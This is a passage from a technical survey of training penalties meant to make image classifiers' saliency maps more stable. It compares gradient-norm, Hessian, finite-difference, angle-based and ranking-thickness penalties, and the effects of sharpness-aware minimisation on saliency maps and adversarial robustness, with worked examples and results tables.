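A developer who wants steadier maps can add a penalty on the gradient's size or curvature to the training loss, instead of using adversarial training. Several such penalties are called "curvature regularisation", but they measure different things. Two of those below use only first derivatives, so they can leave the curvature of the class score unchanged. The others respond to that curvature, but they need more computation or are noisier.

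### The gradient-norm penalty

The simplest penalty adds the squared length of the loss gradient:

ℓ + λ‖∇ₓℓ‖²

Here ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual cross-entropy loss is ℓ = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true class. For a correctly classified input, the penalty therefore acts on the gradient that Mehrpanah and colleagues use as their saliency map. They call the method "explicit curvature regularization", although the formula contains no second derivatives.

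At each training step, a forward pass gives the loss and a backward pass gives its gradient with respect to the input. The trainer adds the squared length of this gradient to the loss and differentiates the total with respect to the weights. This requires double backpropagation, which slows training.

The link to curvature comes from the Gauss–Newton approximation. The input Hessian of the cross-entropy loss has two parts:

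G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)∇²zᵢ

As before, each row of J is the input gradient of one logit zᵢ, and p is the vector of class probabilities. The label yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The approximation keeps the first part, which needs only first derivatives, and drops the second, which contains the curvature of the logits. The logits have no curvature inside one linear piece of a ReLU network, so the approximation is exact there.

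The first part can also be expressed through the gradients of the log-probabilities:

Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J = Σ_c p_c (∇log p_c)(∇log p_c)ᵀ

This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so its largest eigenvalue is at most their sum, Σ_c p_c‖∇log p_c‖². The Gauss–Newton part of the curvature is therefore small when the log-probability gradients are small.

The penalty includes only the gradient for the true class. If the labels of similar inputs occur with the frequencies the network predicts, the penalty equals the full sum over classes on average, but the two can differ a lot for a single input. In a two-class network that gives the true class probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)²‖∇f‖², where f is the difference between the logits, and the largest Gauss–Newton eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖∇f‖². They are equal at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99 the penalty is about a hundredth of the eigenvalue. As in adversarial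 training, confidently classified inputs contribute very little.

The approximation fails when the curvature is in the logits. In the two-variable example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ½k·x₂², the gradient at the origin is (1, 0) and both classes have probability 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25λ for every k. The penalty at that point therefore doesn't discourage the curvature that an attacker can use to rotate the map. Nearby training points help, as they did for adversarial training. For positive examples at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), the penalty is about 0.48λ when k = 10 and 0.25λ when k = 1, so training on them favours the lower curvature.

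Limiting gradient length also gives a weaker guarantee than limiting curvature. Wang and colleagues use the triangle inequality to show that if no gradient in a neighbourhood is longer than L, the saliency maps at two points in it differ by at most 2L. This bound stays the same however small the shift between the points, whereas a curvature bound shrinks with the shift. Two gradients of length L can still point in opposite directions, which would give the sensitivity score R its worst value, 2. The penalty nevertheless did well when Mehrpanah and colleagues tested it, cutting R for a ResNet-50 from 0.61 to 0.11.

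### The largest eigenvalue

In 2020 Wang and colleagues introduced Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), which penalises the largest eigenvalue ξ of the Gauss–Newton matrix:

ℓ + λ·ξ( Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J )

The eigenvalue bound on how far a saliency map can move motivated the curvature penalty. The penalty uses the Hessian of the loss instead of the Hessian of the logits so that it works for ReLU networks.

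For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values, this is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix. Wang and colleagues avoid decomposing it by writing diag(p) − ppᵀ as MMᵀ and setting B = JᵀM. The large matrix is then BBᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as BᵀB, a matrix with one row and one column per class. Training therefore only requires computing the largest eigenvalue of a 10 by 10 matrix. Forming J still takes a backward pass for each class, which is manageable for 10 classes but slow for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

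Despite its name, SSR is close to the gradient-norm penalty. With two classes, its eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖∇f‖², so the two penalties differ only in how much they weight each input. In the two-variable example, this closed form gives 0.25 at the origin for every k. In a ReLU network, the closed form misses the jumps in the gradient between linear pieces. SSR can still reduce these jumps indirectly, because it shrinks the differences between the classes' logit gradients on each side of a boundary.

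Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and attacked its saliency maps for 500 images. They used the top-pixel attack of Ghorbani and colleagues and the target-map attack of Dombrowski and colleagues. Each attack ran for 50 steps and could change each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They report the area under each score's curve across these four limits. The table shows those areas converted to averages for the top-pixel attack, with the gradient multiplied by the input as the map.

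| Training | Training accuracy | Top-20 overlap | Rank correlation | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not given | 17% | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| SSR | 81.2% | 23% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| PGD adversarial training | 82.9% | 14% | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| IG-NORM | 49.5% | 52% | 0.92 | 0.04 |

SSR improved on ordinary training by every measure, although an attacker could still displace more than three-quarters of the top 20 pixels. IG-NORM, the explanation-targeted method based on integrated gradients, produced much more stable maps, but its network reached only 49.5% training accuracy. Tripling the weight of the SSR penalty lowered training accuracy from 81% to 62% and did not consistently make the maps more stable.

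The comparison with adversarial training is less informative because Wang and colleagues limited the training perturbations to a Euclidean length of 0.25 on the 0 to 255 scale, less than one unit of change in a single pixel. They observed that adversarial training gave much better results when pixel values ran from 0 to 1, where the same limit allows a far larger change. Even with the tiny limit, PGD training achieved 35% overlap under the target-map attack, compared with 27% for SSR.

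They also used a more realistic limit of 8 units per pixel to attack a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet. Its maps kept 74% of their top 1,000 pixels on average, compared with 24% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Kamath and colleagues had found the opposite for the plain gradient under random perturbations, so the result may depend on multiplying the gradient by the input.

### The whole Hessian

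In 2020 Dombrowski and colleagues penalised the curvature of the class score itself. Their loss is

ℓ + ζ‖H‖²,

where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm of the input Hessian and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-variable example, ‖H‖² is k², so the penalty is 100ζ for k = 10 and only ζ for k = 1, even if the origin is the sole training point.

Computing every entry of H would take one backward pass per input value, so they estimate the norm from a random direction.

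1. Draw a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Compute the gradient ∇f and take its dot product with v, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the input. The result is the vector Hv.
4. Use ‖Hv‖² as the estimate of ‖H‖², and differentiate it with respect to the weights.

The estimate is correct on average. Each entry of Hv is a sum of terms Hᵢⱼvⱼ, so its square is the sum of the terms Hᵢⱼ²vⱼ² plus cross terms. On average, vⱼ² is 1 and the cross terms are zero, which leaves the sum of the squared entries of H.

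An estimate from a single draw could still be far off. In the two-variable example it is k²v₂², which is close to zero whenever v₂ is. On real networks, Dombrowski and colleagues found a relative error of only 6% with one draw per image. An error this small requires the curvature to be spread over many directions. If those directions were equally curved, there would need to be roughly 100 of them, and the Frobenius norm would be about ten times the largest eigenvalue. Penalising the norm therefore reduces curvature in many directions at once, whereas SSR reduces only the largest eigenvalue of its matrix at each step.

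Their bound on how far a saliency map can move requires a limit on the Hessian norm along the whole path from the original input to the perturbed one, but the penalty lowers the norm only at the training points. The penalty therefore does not certify the map of any particular image.

Dombrowski and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 120 combinations of penalty strength, activation smoothness and weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every update. They compared the resulting networks using the noise test described earlier, measuring the Pearson correlation between the original and perturbed maps. The results below are for the highest noise level, 2.5% of the input range, and the softplus networks use β = 10.

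| Network | Accuracy | Hessian norm | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.8% | – | 0.32 |
| ReLU, weight decay | 88.6% | – | 0.45 |
| Softplus, weight decay | 88.8% | 91.7 | 0.49 |
| Same, ζ = 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 17.7 | 0.73 |
| Same, ζ = 10⁻⁴ | 86.5% | 3.1 | 0.88 |
| Same, ζ = 10⁻² | 82.7% | 0.4 | 0.90 |

A weak penalty raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.73 and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Without weight decay, it raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.73 with no loss of accuracy. Strengthening the penalty from ζ = 10⁻⁴ to ζ = 10⁻² reduced the Hessian norm more than sevenfold and lowered accuracy by almost four points, but barely raised the correlation.

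Other explanation methods benefited too. For integrated gradients, the correlation rose from 0.53 with the plain ReLU network to 0.82 with the network that used weight decay, softplus and ζ = 10⁻⁶. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes importance back through the network by its own rules, the correlation rose from 0.91 to 0.98.

The tests used random noise rather than an attack, and the penalty helped less against salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels black or white. The correlation also doesn't register changes of sign, because Dombrowski and colleagues added up the absolute values of each pixel's three colour channels. If every value in a map changed sign, the correlation would still be 1.

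### Smooth activations

Softplus reduces curvature without adding a term to the loss. Dombrowski and colleagues prove an upper bound on the Hessian norm of a fully connected network in terms of the norms of its weight matrices and the largest first and second derivatives of its activation function. For softplus, halving β halves the bound if the weights stay the same. Weight decay also lowers the bound by shrinking the weights.

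A low β alone does not guarantee low curvature, because Dombrowski and colleagues show that a network can exactly offset a change in β by rescaling its first and last layers and its biases. In practice, the networks they trained with different values of β had weights of similar size. Lowering β from 10 to 1 raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.63 but cut accuracy from 88.8% to 86.8%, a worse trade-off than the weak Hessian penalty gave.

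Replacing activations with smooth ones works best before training. When Mehrpanah and colleagues swapped the activations of a trained ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to chance. They also note that vision transformers already use smooth activations by default, so the benefit for those models is unclear.

### Comparing gradients at two points

A trainer can also estimate curvature without computing second derivatives with respect to the input. In 2019 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed this kind of curvature regularisation as a defence for predictions. It uses a finite difference, the change in the loss gradient over a short step of size h in a direction z:

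‖∇ₓℓ(x + hz) − ∇ₓℓ(x)‖² ≈ h²‖Gz‖²

At each training step, the trainer computes the input gradient at both points and adds their squared difference, scaled by a coefficient, to the loss. Updating the model's weights still requires double backpropagation, but this is one level of differentiation fewer than the exact Hessian penalty requires. If z is random, as in Dombrowski and colleagues' estimator, the average over draws of z reflects curvature in every direction. If z points along the loss gradient, the penalty at the origin of the two-variable example does not depend on k, because the curvature is at right angles to the step.

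A finite-difference penalty can also detect a kink that an exact Hessian penalty misses. In the earlier ReLU example, f = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − 0.05), the gradient changes over a step of 0.1 along x₂ from the origin, but the exact Hessian is zero at both ends of the step. However, the finite difference constrains the gradient only at the two points it compares, so a kink just beyond the step does not affect it.

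Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, tested a version of this penalty on saliency maps. They moved every pixel by a random amount within a fixed limit and penalised the distance between the gradients of the true class's logit before and after. This "L2 criterion" gave steadier maps than the Hessian-norm penalty on both of their datasets, but they argue that the criterion has a fault.

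### Matching directions as well as lengths

Software normalises a saliency map before displaying it, so multiplying the whole map by a constant does not change what the viewer sees, but it does change the L2 criterion. Joo and colleagues point out that multiplying the last layer of a network by α also multiplies every logit and every gradient by α. With α = 0.1, the distance between two gradients and the Hessian norm both fall to a tenth of their original values, but the predicted class and the direction of every map stay the same. In the two-variable example with k = 10, this lowers the squared Hessian norm from 100 to 1, but a shift of 0.1 in x₂ still rotates the map by 45°.

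The classification loss limits how far training can shrink the logits, because smaller logits make the network less confident and raise the cross-entropy. A network could still lower the penalty this way without steadying its maps, but whether real networks do so has to be tested. Joo and colleagues give an example from a small two-layer network on synthetic data, where a regulariser that encourages less confident predictions brought two nearby gradients closer together, mostly by shortening them. The gradients still pointed in very different directions.

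In a clearer case from Dombrowski and colleagues, two softplus networks had almost the same accuracy (85.7% and 85.6%) and map correlation (0.73 and 0.72). The Hessian norm was 21.5 in the first, which had no weight decay, and 3.7 in the second, which had strong weight decay. Since the correlation does not depend on the overall size of the map, a likely explanation is that weight decay shrank the gradients along with the Hessian.

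Joo and colleagues propose a criterion based on the angle α between the two gradients:

½(1 − cos α)

The criterion equals sin²(α/2), a quarter of the squared distance between the two unit-length maps. Reducing it for the worst possible shift would therefore directly reduce the sensitivity score R, although Joo and colleagues use random shifts. They prove that, for a small shift of length ε, the criterion is at most about ε‖H‖ divided by the length of the gradient at the shifted point, so shrinking ‖H‖ and the gradient by the same factor does not lower this bound.

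They do not recommend using the angle criterion alone, because a network could keep its gradients aligned throughout the training neighbourhood while they shrink almost to nothing at its edge, and the gradient could reverse just beyond it. Their final method adds both the angle and L2 criteria to the loss, each with its own weight. At each training step, it randomly shifts each image once and computes the gradients at the original and shifted images. It holds the original image's gradient fixed and updates the weights only through the shifted image's gradient. This made training about 25% faster, with no significant difference in accuracy or stability.

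To test the method, Joo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They measured the cosine similarity between plain-gradient maps before and after random changes to the image of up to 16 units per pixel. In a second test, they started with a blank image, restored its pixels in the order given by the map, and averaged the probability of the true class as they did so. A higher average means the map ranks useful pixels first. They repeated this test with maps that a 100-step attack, limited to 2 units per pixel, had pulled towards the image of a frame.

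| Dataset and penalty | Accuracy | Similarity under noise | Insertion score | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 94.0% | 0.72 | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Hessian norm | 93.3% | 0.86 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 93.3% | 0.91 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 and angle | 93.0% | 0.93 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-100, none | 79.0% | 0.79 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet-100, Hessian norm | 78.9% | 0.83 | 42.4 | 33.6 |
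| ImageNet-100, L2 | 78.0% | 0.91 | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-100, L2 and angle | 78.0% | 0.94 | 45.2 | 37.0 |

The combined penalty has the best map scores on both datasets but lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the improvement under noise comes from the L2 criterion, and the angle adds less. These two penalties also have an advantage in the noise test, because training with them uses the same kind of random shift that the test applies. Joo and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its score on this test, considering only settings that lowered accuracy by no more than one point.

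The attack results are more mixed. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the insertion score by 9.1 points without a penalty and by 4.5 points with the combined penalty, so the penalised network's maps resisted it better. On ImageNet-100, the drops were 10.0 and 8.2 points, so the penalised network's higher score after the attack mostly reflects its higher score before it. A network's confidence on partly blank images also affects these scores, so even the drop is an imperfect measure of how far the map moved.

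On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the combined penalty also outperformed an adversarial method that searches for worst-case inputs to align the gradient with the image. Its similarity under noise was 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the adversarial method, and its insertion score after the attack was 35.8, compared with 34.0. Accuracy was almost the same. In this test, random shifts worked at least as well as a search that needs more computation.

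### Protecting the ranking of features

Chen and colleagues showed in 2022 that overlap and distance can rank the same maps in opposite orders. They argue that Hessian penalties have a basic limit, because even a small change in a map can change which features appear most important. Their argument is based on the gap between two features' scores, h = mᵢ − mⱼ, where feature i ranks above feature j.

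To first order, a shift δ changes the gap h between the scores of features i and j by (Hᵢ − Hⱼ)·δ, where Hᵢ is row i of the input Hessian. An attacker who can make shifts of length up to ε can therefore reverse the two features if ε‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖ is greater than h. This means the same Hessian can allow an attacker to reorder one pair of features but not another. If ε is 0.1, for example, an attacker can swap features with scores of 0.50 and 0.49 when their rows differ by more than 0.1, but the rows must differ by more than 4 if the scores are 0.90 and 0.50.

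Chen and colleagues measure the stability of a ranking by its "thickness". For a pair of features, this is the average gap along the straight line from the input to a perturbed copy, averaged over many copies. They prove that it is at least

h − ½ε‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖.

If the Hessian shrinks to zero, the thickness approaches h. A Hessian penalty can therefore preserve a network's existing gap, but it does not widen a narrow one.

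Their method, R2ET (Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness), adds a reward for wide gaps:

ℓ − λ₁·Σ(mᵢ − mⱼ) + λ₂‖H‖

The sum covers every pair of one top feature and one feature outside the top group. A faster version compares only features just above the cut-off with those just below it, since these are the most likely to swap. At each training step, the trainer computes the map and the Hessian term at the original input and does not search for a perturbed copy. Setting λ₁ to zero leaves an ordinary Hessian penalty.

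A positive thickness does not guarantee that the ranking stays the same. In the two-variable example with k = 15, a shift of 0.1 in x₂ changes the gap from 1 at the origin to −0.5, so x₂ now ranks above x₁. The average gap over the shift is still 0.25, which equals the lower bound.

Chen and colleagues also prove that R2ET's objective is equivalent to a form of adversarial training in which the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each pair of features, within a shared limit. A real attacker has to use one perturbation for all pairs, so the proof does not show that R2ET is equivalent to training against an actual explanation attack.

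The results for SSR support the case against relying on curvature alone. On CIFAR-10, SSR reduced the cosine distance between attacked and original maps by about a third, but raised the overlap of the top 20 pixels only from 17% to 23%. Chen and colleagues report that R2ET kept rankings more stable than Hessian penalties and adversarial training did, across several network architectures and types of data.

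The gap has the same weakness as the L2 criterion, since multiplying a map by a constant changes every gap without changing the ranking. The Hessian rows change by the same factor, so the ratio of the gap to the difference between the rows determines how large a shift the attacker needs. Chen and colleagues tried to optimise a ratio of this kind, but training became less stable and rarely converged. R2ET therefore treats the gap and the Hessian as separate terms, and the developer has to choose how to balance them.

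## Sharpness-aware minimisation and its indirect effect on saliency maps

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses only derivatives with respect to the weights, whereas the penalties in the previous section all act on derivatives with respect to the input. Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2020 to improve generalisation, a network's accuracy on data outside its training set. It builds on the older idea that networks tend to generalise better when small changes to their trained weights barely raise the loss. The method does not involve saliency maps, so any effect on them is indirect.

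### The objective and the two steps

SAM looks for weights θ such that the loss stays low everywhere within a distance ρ of them:

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} L(θ + δ)

Here L is the training loss and δ is a shift of the weights. The formula matches the objective of adversarial training, except that the perturbation applies to the weights instead of the input. SAM also applies one shift to a whole batch, whereas adversarial training finds a separate shift for every image.

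As with adversarial training, there is no formula for the inner maximum for a deep network. Chen and Zhou (2026) describe the usual two-step approximation in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*.

1. Compute the weight gradient g₀ = ∇L(θ) and climb a distance ρ along it, to θ′ = θ + ρ·g₀/‖g₀‖.
2. Compute the gradient g₁ = ∇L(θ′) at the new point, return to θ, and update the original weights with it: θ ← θ − η·g₁, where η is the learning rate.

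Dividing by ‖g₀‖ makes the climb the same length however steep the loss is. Since θ′ depends on θ, the exact gradient of L(θ′) with respect to θ has an extra factor containing second derivatives, which SAM leaves out to save computation.

SAM's climb can shift the update towards directions in which the loss is more curved. Suppose the loss is ½θ₁² + 5θ₂², which is ten times as curved along θ₂ as along θ₁, and the weights are (1, 0.1). The gradient is (1, 1), so ordinary gradient descent lowers both weights equally. With ρ = 0.1, SAM first climbs to about (1.07, 0.17), where the gradient is (1.07, 1.71), so its update lowers θ₂ about 60% more than θ₁.

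The same thing happens in general. If Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, then for a small ρ

g₁ ≈ g₀ + ρ·Qg₀/‖g₀‖.

The second term is the gradient of ρ‖∇L(θ)‖, so to first order SAM performs gradient descent on the ordinary loss plus a penalty of ρ times the norm of the weight gradient. It avoids double backpropagation by using a second gradient evaluation instead of computing second derivatives.

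Chen and Zhou warn that this update may not minimise the highest loss in the neighbourhood, because SAM computes the gradient at θ′ but applies it at θ. They plotted the loss around the weights of a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The gradient g₁ pointed closer to the highest nearby loss than g₀ did, but was often only a rough match for that direction. In a simulation on a two-dimensional test function, a second climbing step made the direction worse. SAM thus lowers parameter sharpness only approximately, and its effect on sharpness with respect to the input is a separate question.

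### From weight gradients to input gradients

Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two kinds of sharpness using a bound from earlier work by Dherin, Gamba and their colleagues. The bound relies on each layer of a network multiplying its weights by its input, so the same signal appears in the gradients with respect to both.

Take a fully connected network with score f. Layer l receives a vector hₗ₋₁ and multiplies it by a weight matrix Wₗ. Let gₗ be the gradient of f with respect to the product Wₗhₗ₋₁, and let Aₗ₋₁ be the matrix of derivatives of hₗ₋₁ with respect to the input x. The chain rule gives

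∇f with respect to Wₗ = gₗhₗ₋₁ᵀ

∇f with respect to x = Aₗ₋₁ᵀWₗᵀgₗ.

The length of the weight gradient is exactly ‖gₗ‖·‖hₗ₋₁‖. The length of the input gradient is at most ‖Aₗ₋₁‖·‖Wₗ‖·‖gₗ‖, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Eliminating ‖gₗ‖ and adding up the layers gives

‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖∇_θf‖² / c(x), with c(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ₋₁‖² / (‖Wₗ‖²·‖Aₗ₋₁‖²).

For the first layer, h₀ is the input and ‖A₀‖ is 1, so its term in c(x) is ‖x‖²/‖W₁‖². The other terms compare the size of the signal entering a layer with how much that signal changes with the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe c(x) as a weighted signal-to-noise ratio. If c(x) stays fixed, shrinking the weight gradient must eventually shrink the input gradient.

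The Gauss–Newton approximation, this time applied to the weights, links sharpness to the size of the weight gradients. With a squared-error loss, the sum of the Gauss–Newton matrix's eigenvalues is proportional to the average squared length of the outputs' gradients with respect to the weights. A network in a flat region therefore has small weight gradients, and the bound then limits its input gradients too.

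This derivation does not apply unchanged to networks with convolutional layers or skip connections, and ResNets have both. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at many positions in the image, so contributions to the weight gradient can cancel. A skip connection carries a signal around a layer, which lets part of the input gradient bypass that layer's weights.

### Why the bound gives no guarantee

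An upper bound on an input gradient can fall while the gradient grows. For example, the bound could drop from 10 to 5 while the gradient grows from 1 to 4. Training also changes c(x), because every term in it depends on the weights.

In a one-layer model, f = w·x, the saliency map is w and the weight gradient is x, so the bound depends on the weights only through the factor c(x). Since c(x) = ‖x‖²/‖w‖², the bound reduces to ‖w‖² ≤ ‖w‖², which is true but puts no limit on the map.

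With two layers, the weight gradient can change a great deal while the map stays the same. Consider

f(x) = a·relu(b·x)

at x = 1, with positive weights a and b. The output is ab, and the saliency map has the single entry ab. The derivative of f with respect to a is b, and the derivative with respect to b is a, so the squared length of the weight gradient is a² + b². Moving from a = b = 1 to a = 10 and b = 0.1 leaves ab equal to 1, so it leaves the function and its map unchanged for every input.

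| Weights | Output | Saliency map | Squared weight gradient | c(x) | Lowest output within ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.86 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | about 100 | about 100 | 0 |

The squared weight gradient and c(x) both grow fiftyfold, so their ratio still equals the squared map. The last column shows how differently SAM treats the two settings. When a and b are both 1, a weight shift of length 0.1 can lower the output only to 0.86. In the second setting, the same size of shift can reduce b, and therefore the output, to zero.

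SAM could therefore move a network from the second setting to the first, reducing the squared weight gradient from about 100 to 2, and leave every saliency map unchanged. A measured drop in parameter sharpness does not by itself show that the maps have become steadier.

The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose training sets the weights w and k in a version of the earlier two-variable function:

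f(x₁, x₂) = w·x₁ + ½k·x₂²

The weight gradient of f is (x₁, ½x₂²), which is the same for every k. But with w = 1, moving x₂ from 0 to 0.1 rotates the map by about 6° when k = 1 and by 45° when k = 10. A larger k affects the bound only through the factor c(x), which it lowers, loosening the bound.

The bound also requires a small weight gradient for each example, whereas SAM acts on the gradient of the batch's average loss, in which the examples' gradients can cancel. In addition, the bound limits only the size of the input gradient, and as with the gradient-norm penalty, a smaller gradient does not necessarily rotate less.

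Mehrpanah and colleagues use the bound mainly to argue for training with a large learning rate, as a way to reach flat weights with less computation. Their argument assumes that c(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises. They tested this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST and found that c(x) rose with the learning rate, most clearly late in training. This supports the assumption for one small network, but they did not vary SAM's ρ in the test.

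### Adjusting the climb for the scale of the weights

The rescaling example also exposes a flaw in SAM as a measure of flatness. A shift of 0.1 is small for a weight of 10 but wipes out a weight of 0.1. Adaptive SAM (ASAM), which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, makes the permitted shift proportional to each weight. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give its constraint as

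‖T⁻¹δ‖ ≤ ρ,

where T is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the absolute values of the weights plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The climb becomes

δ = ρ·T²∇L / ‖T∇L‖.

Without the small constant, ASAM with ρ = 0.1 shifts each weight in the rescaling example by about 7% of its own value, which lowers the output to 0.86 in both settings. ASAM depends on the length of T∇f, whose square is 2 in both settings. With the constant at 0.01, the value Ueno and colleagues use, the squared lengths are 2.04 and 2.21, so the adjustment is approximate.

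ASAM removes the false difference between two copies of the same function, but that does not mean it controls the saliency map. In the rescaling example, the squared length of T∇f is 2(ab)², which depends only on the output. In the one-layer model, it is the sum of (wᵢxᵢ)² over the features, which is the squared length of the gradient multiplied elementwise by the input. A feature that is zero in every training image adds nothing to that sum, however large its entry in the plain gradient map.

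Unlike the plain weight gradient, ASAM responds to the curvature k in the two-variable function, but only weakly. For a training example at (0, 0.1), the squared length of T∇f is 0.000025 when k = 1 and 0.0025 when k = 10. For an example at (1, 0.1) with w = 1, it is almost exactly 1 for both values of k, because the term for x₁ dominates.

### Robustness to attacks on predictions

Most experimental evidence about SAM and small input changes concerns predictions. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, SAM and adversarial training, then tested them on attacked images. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly. The limits on how much an attack could change an image are on a scale of 0 to 255, and apply either to each pixel value or to the Euclidean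 length of the whole change.

| Training | No attack | 1 unit per pixel | 2 units per pixel | Length 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 21.2% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 78.0% | 19.6% | 3.0% | 27.2% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 28.3% | 6.5% | 36.2% |
| Adversarial, 1 unit per pixel | 73.1% | 60.4% | 46.6% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial, 8 units per pixel | 60.4% | 55.1% | 50.4% | 54.3% |

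SAM with ρ = 0.4 doubled accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1 unit, and it also improved accuracy on clean images. But with a limit of 2 units, SAM's accuracy fell to 6.5%, compared with 46.6% for the network trained on 1-unit attacks.

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), a larger study by an overlapping group, found the same pattern. It used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, so a network is less likely to look robust only because one attack failed. On the two CIFAR datasets, the attack could change each image by a Euclidean length of at most 32 units. Each cell below gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

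| Dataset | Ordinary training | SAM, ρ = 0.4 | Adversarial training, length 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5%, 31.7% | 94.7%, 51.8% | 89.2%, 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.5%, 11.4% | 78.7%, 25.4% | 64.2%, 57.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.4%, 2.5% | 57.9%, 10.3% | 41.6%, 32.8% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most. Their own results with weaker adversarial training narrow the case for this. On CIFAR-100, training against changes of length 16 gave 74.3% accuracy without an attack and 57.9% under attack. Its clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than that of SAM with ρ = 0.4, but its accuracy under attack was more than double SAM's.

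The size of SAM's gain also depends on the baseline. The study opens with a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, but the 3.4% is for the Adam optimiser. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the baseline in the table, already reaches 11.4%. The gain is also smaller on other architectures. On CIFAR-10, one SAM setting raised the main network's accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 43.6%. The same setting raised a wider ResNet's accuracy only from 39.6% to 42.0%, and a vision transformer's from 21.3% to 24.2%.

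SAM did not help against every kind of change. On CIFAR-10 images with added fog, snow and other common corruptions, SAM with ρ = 0.3 averaged 32.6% accuracy, compared with 34.9% for ordinary training. On film reviews, however, SAM cut the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

ASAM, which adjusts SAM for the scale of the weights, did not increase the protection. For ρ between 0.3 and 0.5, its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was between 39.9% and 44.2%. Plain SAM reached 51.8% at ρ = 0.4 and 58.4% at ρ = 0.5. Its result at ρ = 0.3 is uncertain because the paper reports 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. The comparison may also be unfair to ASAM, because its ρ is relative to the size of each weight and the same value can mean a much smaller change to the weights.

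#### Why shifting the weights protects against input changes

Both papers explain SAM's effect with a single linear layer, which computes Wx. An input change δ adds Wδ to the result, and a weight change Δ adds Δx. For any one input the two can match exactly. Choosing

Δ = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²

gives Δx = Wδ, so the later layers receive the same signal as they would under the input attack. The length of this Δ is at most ‖W‖·‖δ‖/‖x‖. If no shift of the first-layer weights up to length ρ changes the prediction for x, then no input change shorter than ρ‖x‖/‖W‖ can change it either. The ratio ‖x‖/‖W‖ is the square root of the first-layer term in c(x).

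SAM gives much less of this protection than adversarial training, probably partly because it takes a single ascent step in the weights for a whole batch. A weight change that imitates an attack on one image will generally have a different effect on the next, whereas an attacker can tailor a change to each image.

Wei and colleagues also prove a result about a linear classifier trained on a simplified problem, comparing its weight on one reliable feature with its weights on many weaker ones. The reliable feature gives the correct label with probability p, and small perturbations cannot change its sign. The weaker features are normally distributed, with a small mean η in the direction of the correct label, so an attacker can easily push them the wrong way.

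Adversarial training with a limit of ε multiplies this relative weight by η/(η − ε). SAM with a weight shift of up to ε multiplies it by approximately 1 + ⅔ε². With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the relative weight and SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. Because ε measures different things in the two methods, the comparison shows only that SAM acts in the same direction as adversarial training and that its effect is very small when ε is small.

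The saliency map of a linear classifier is its weight vector, which no explanation attack can change, so the proof does not show whether SAM makes explanations more robust. Training with SAM changes which features score highly in that map.

The experiments on deep networks are more relevant, but they don't establish why SAM makes predictions more robust. Smaller input gradients could be the cause, since they would make a small attack less effective, as the bound suggests. A larger gap between the correct class's score and those of its rivals could also protect the prediction, but it wouldn't stabilise the saliency map. Adversarially trained networks with nearly identical robustness to prediction attacks can have saliency maps of very different stability, so SAM's smaller gain in prediction robustness is weak evidence about the stability of its maps.

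### The dispute over flatness

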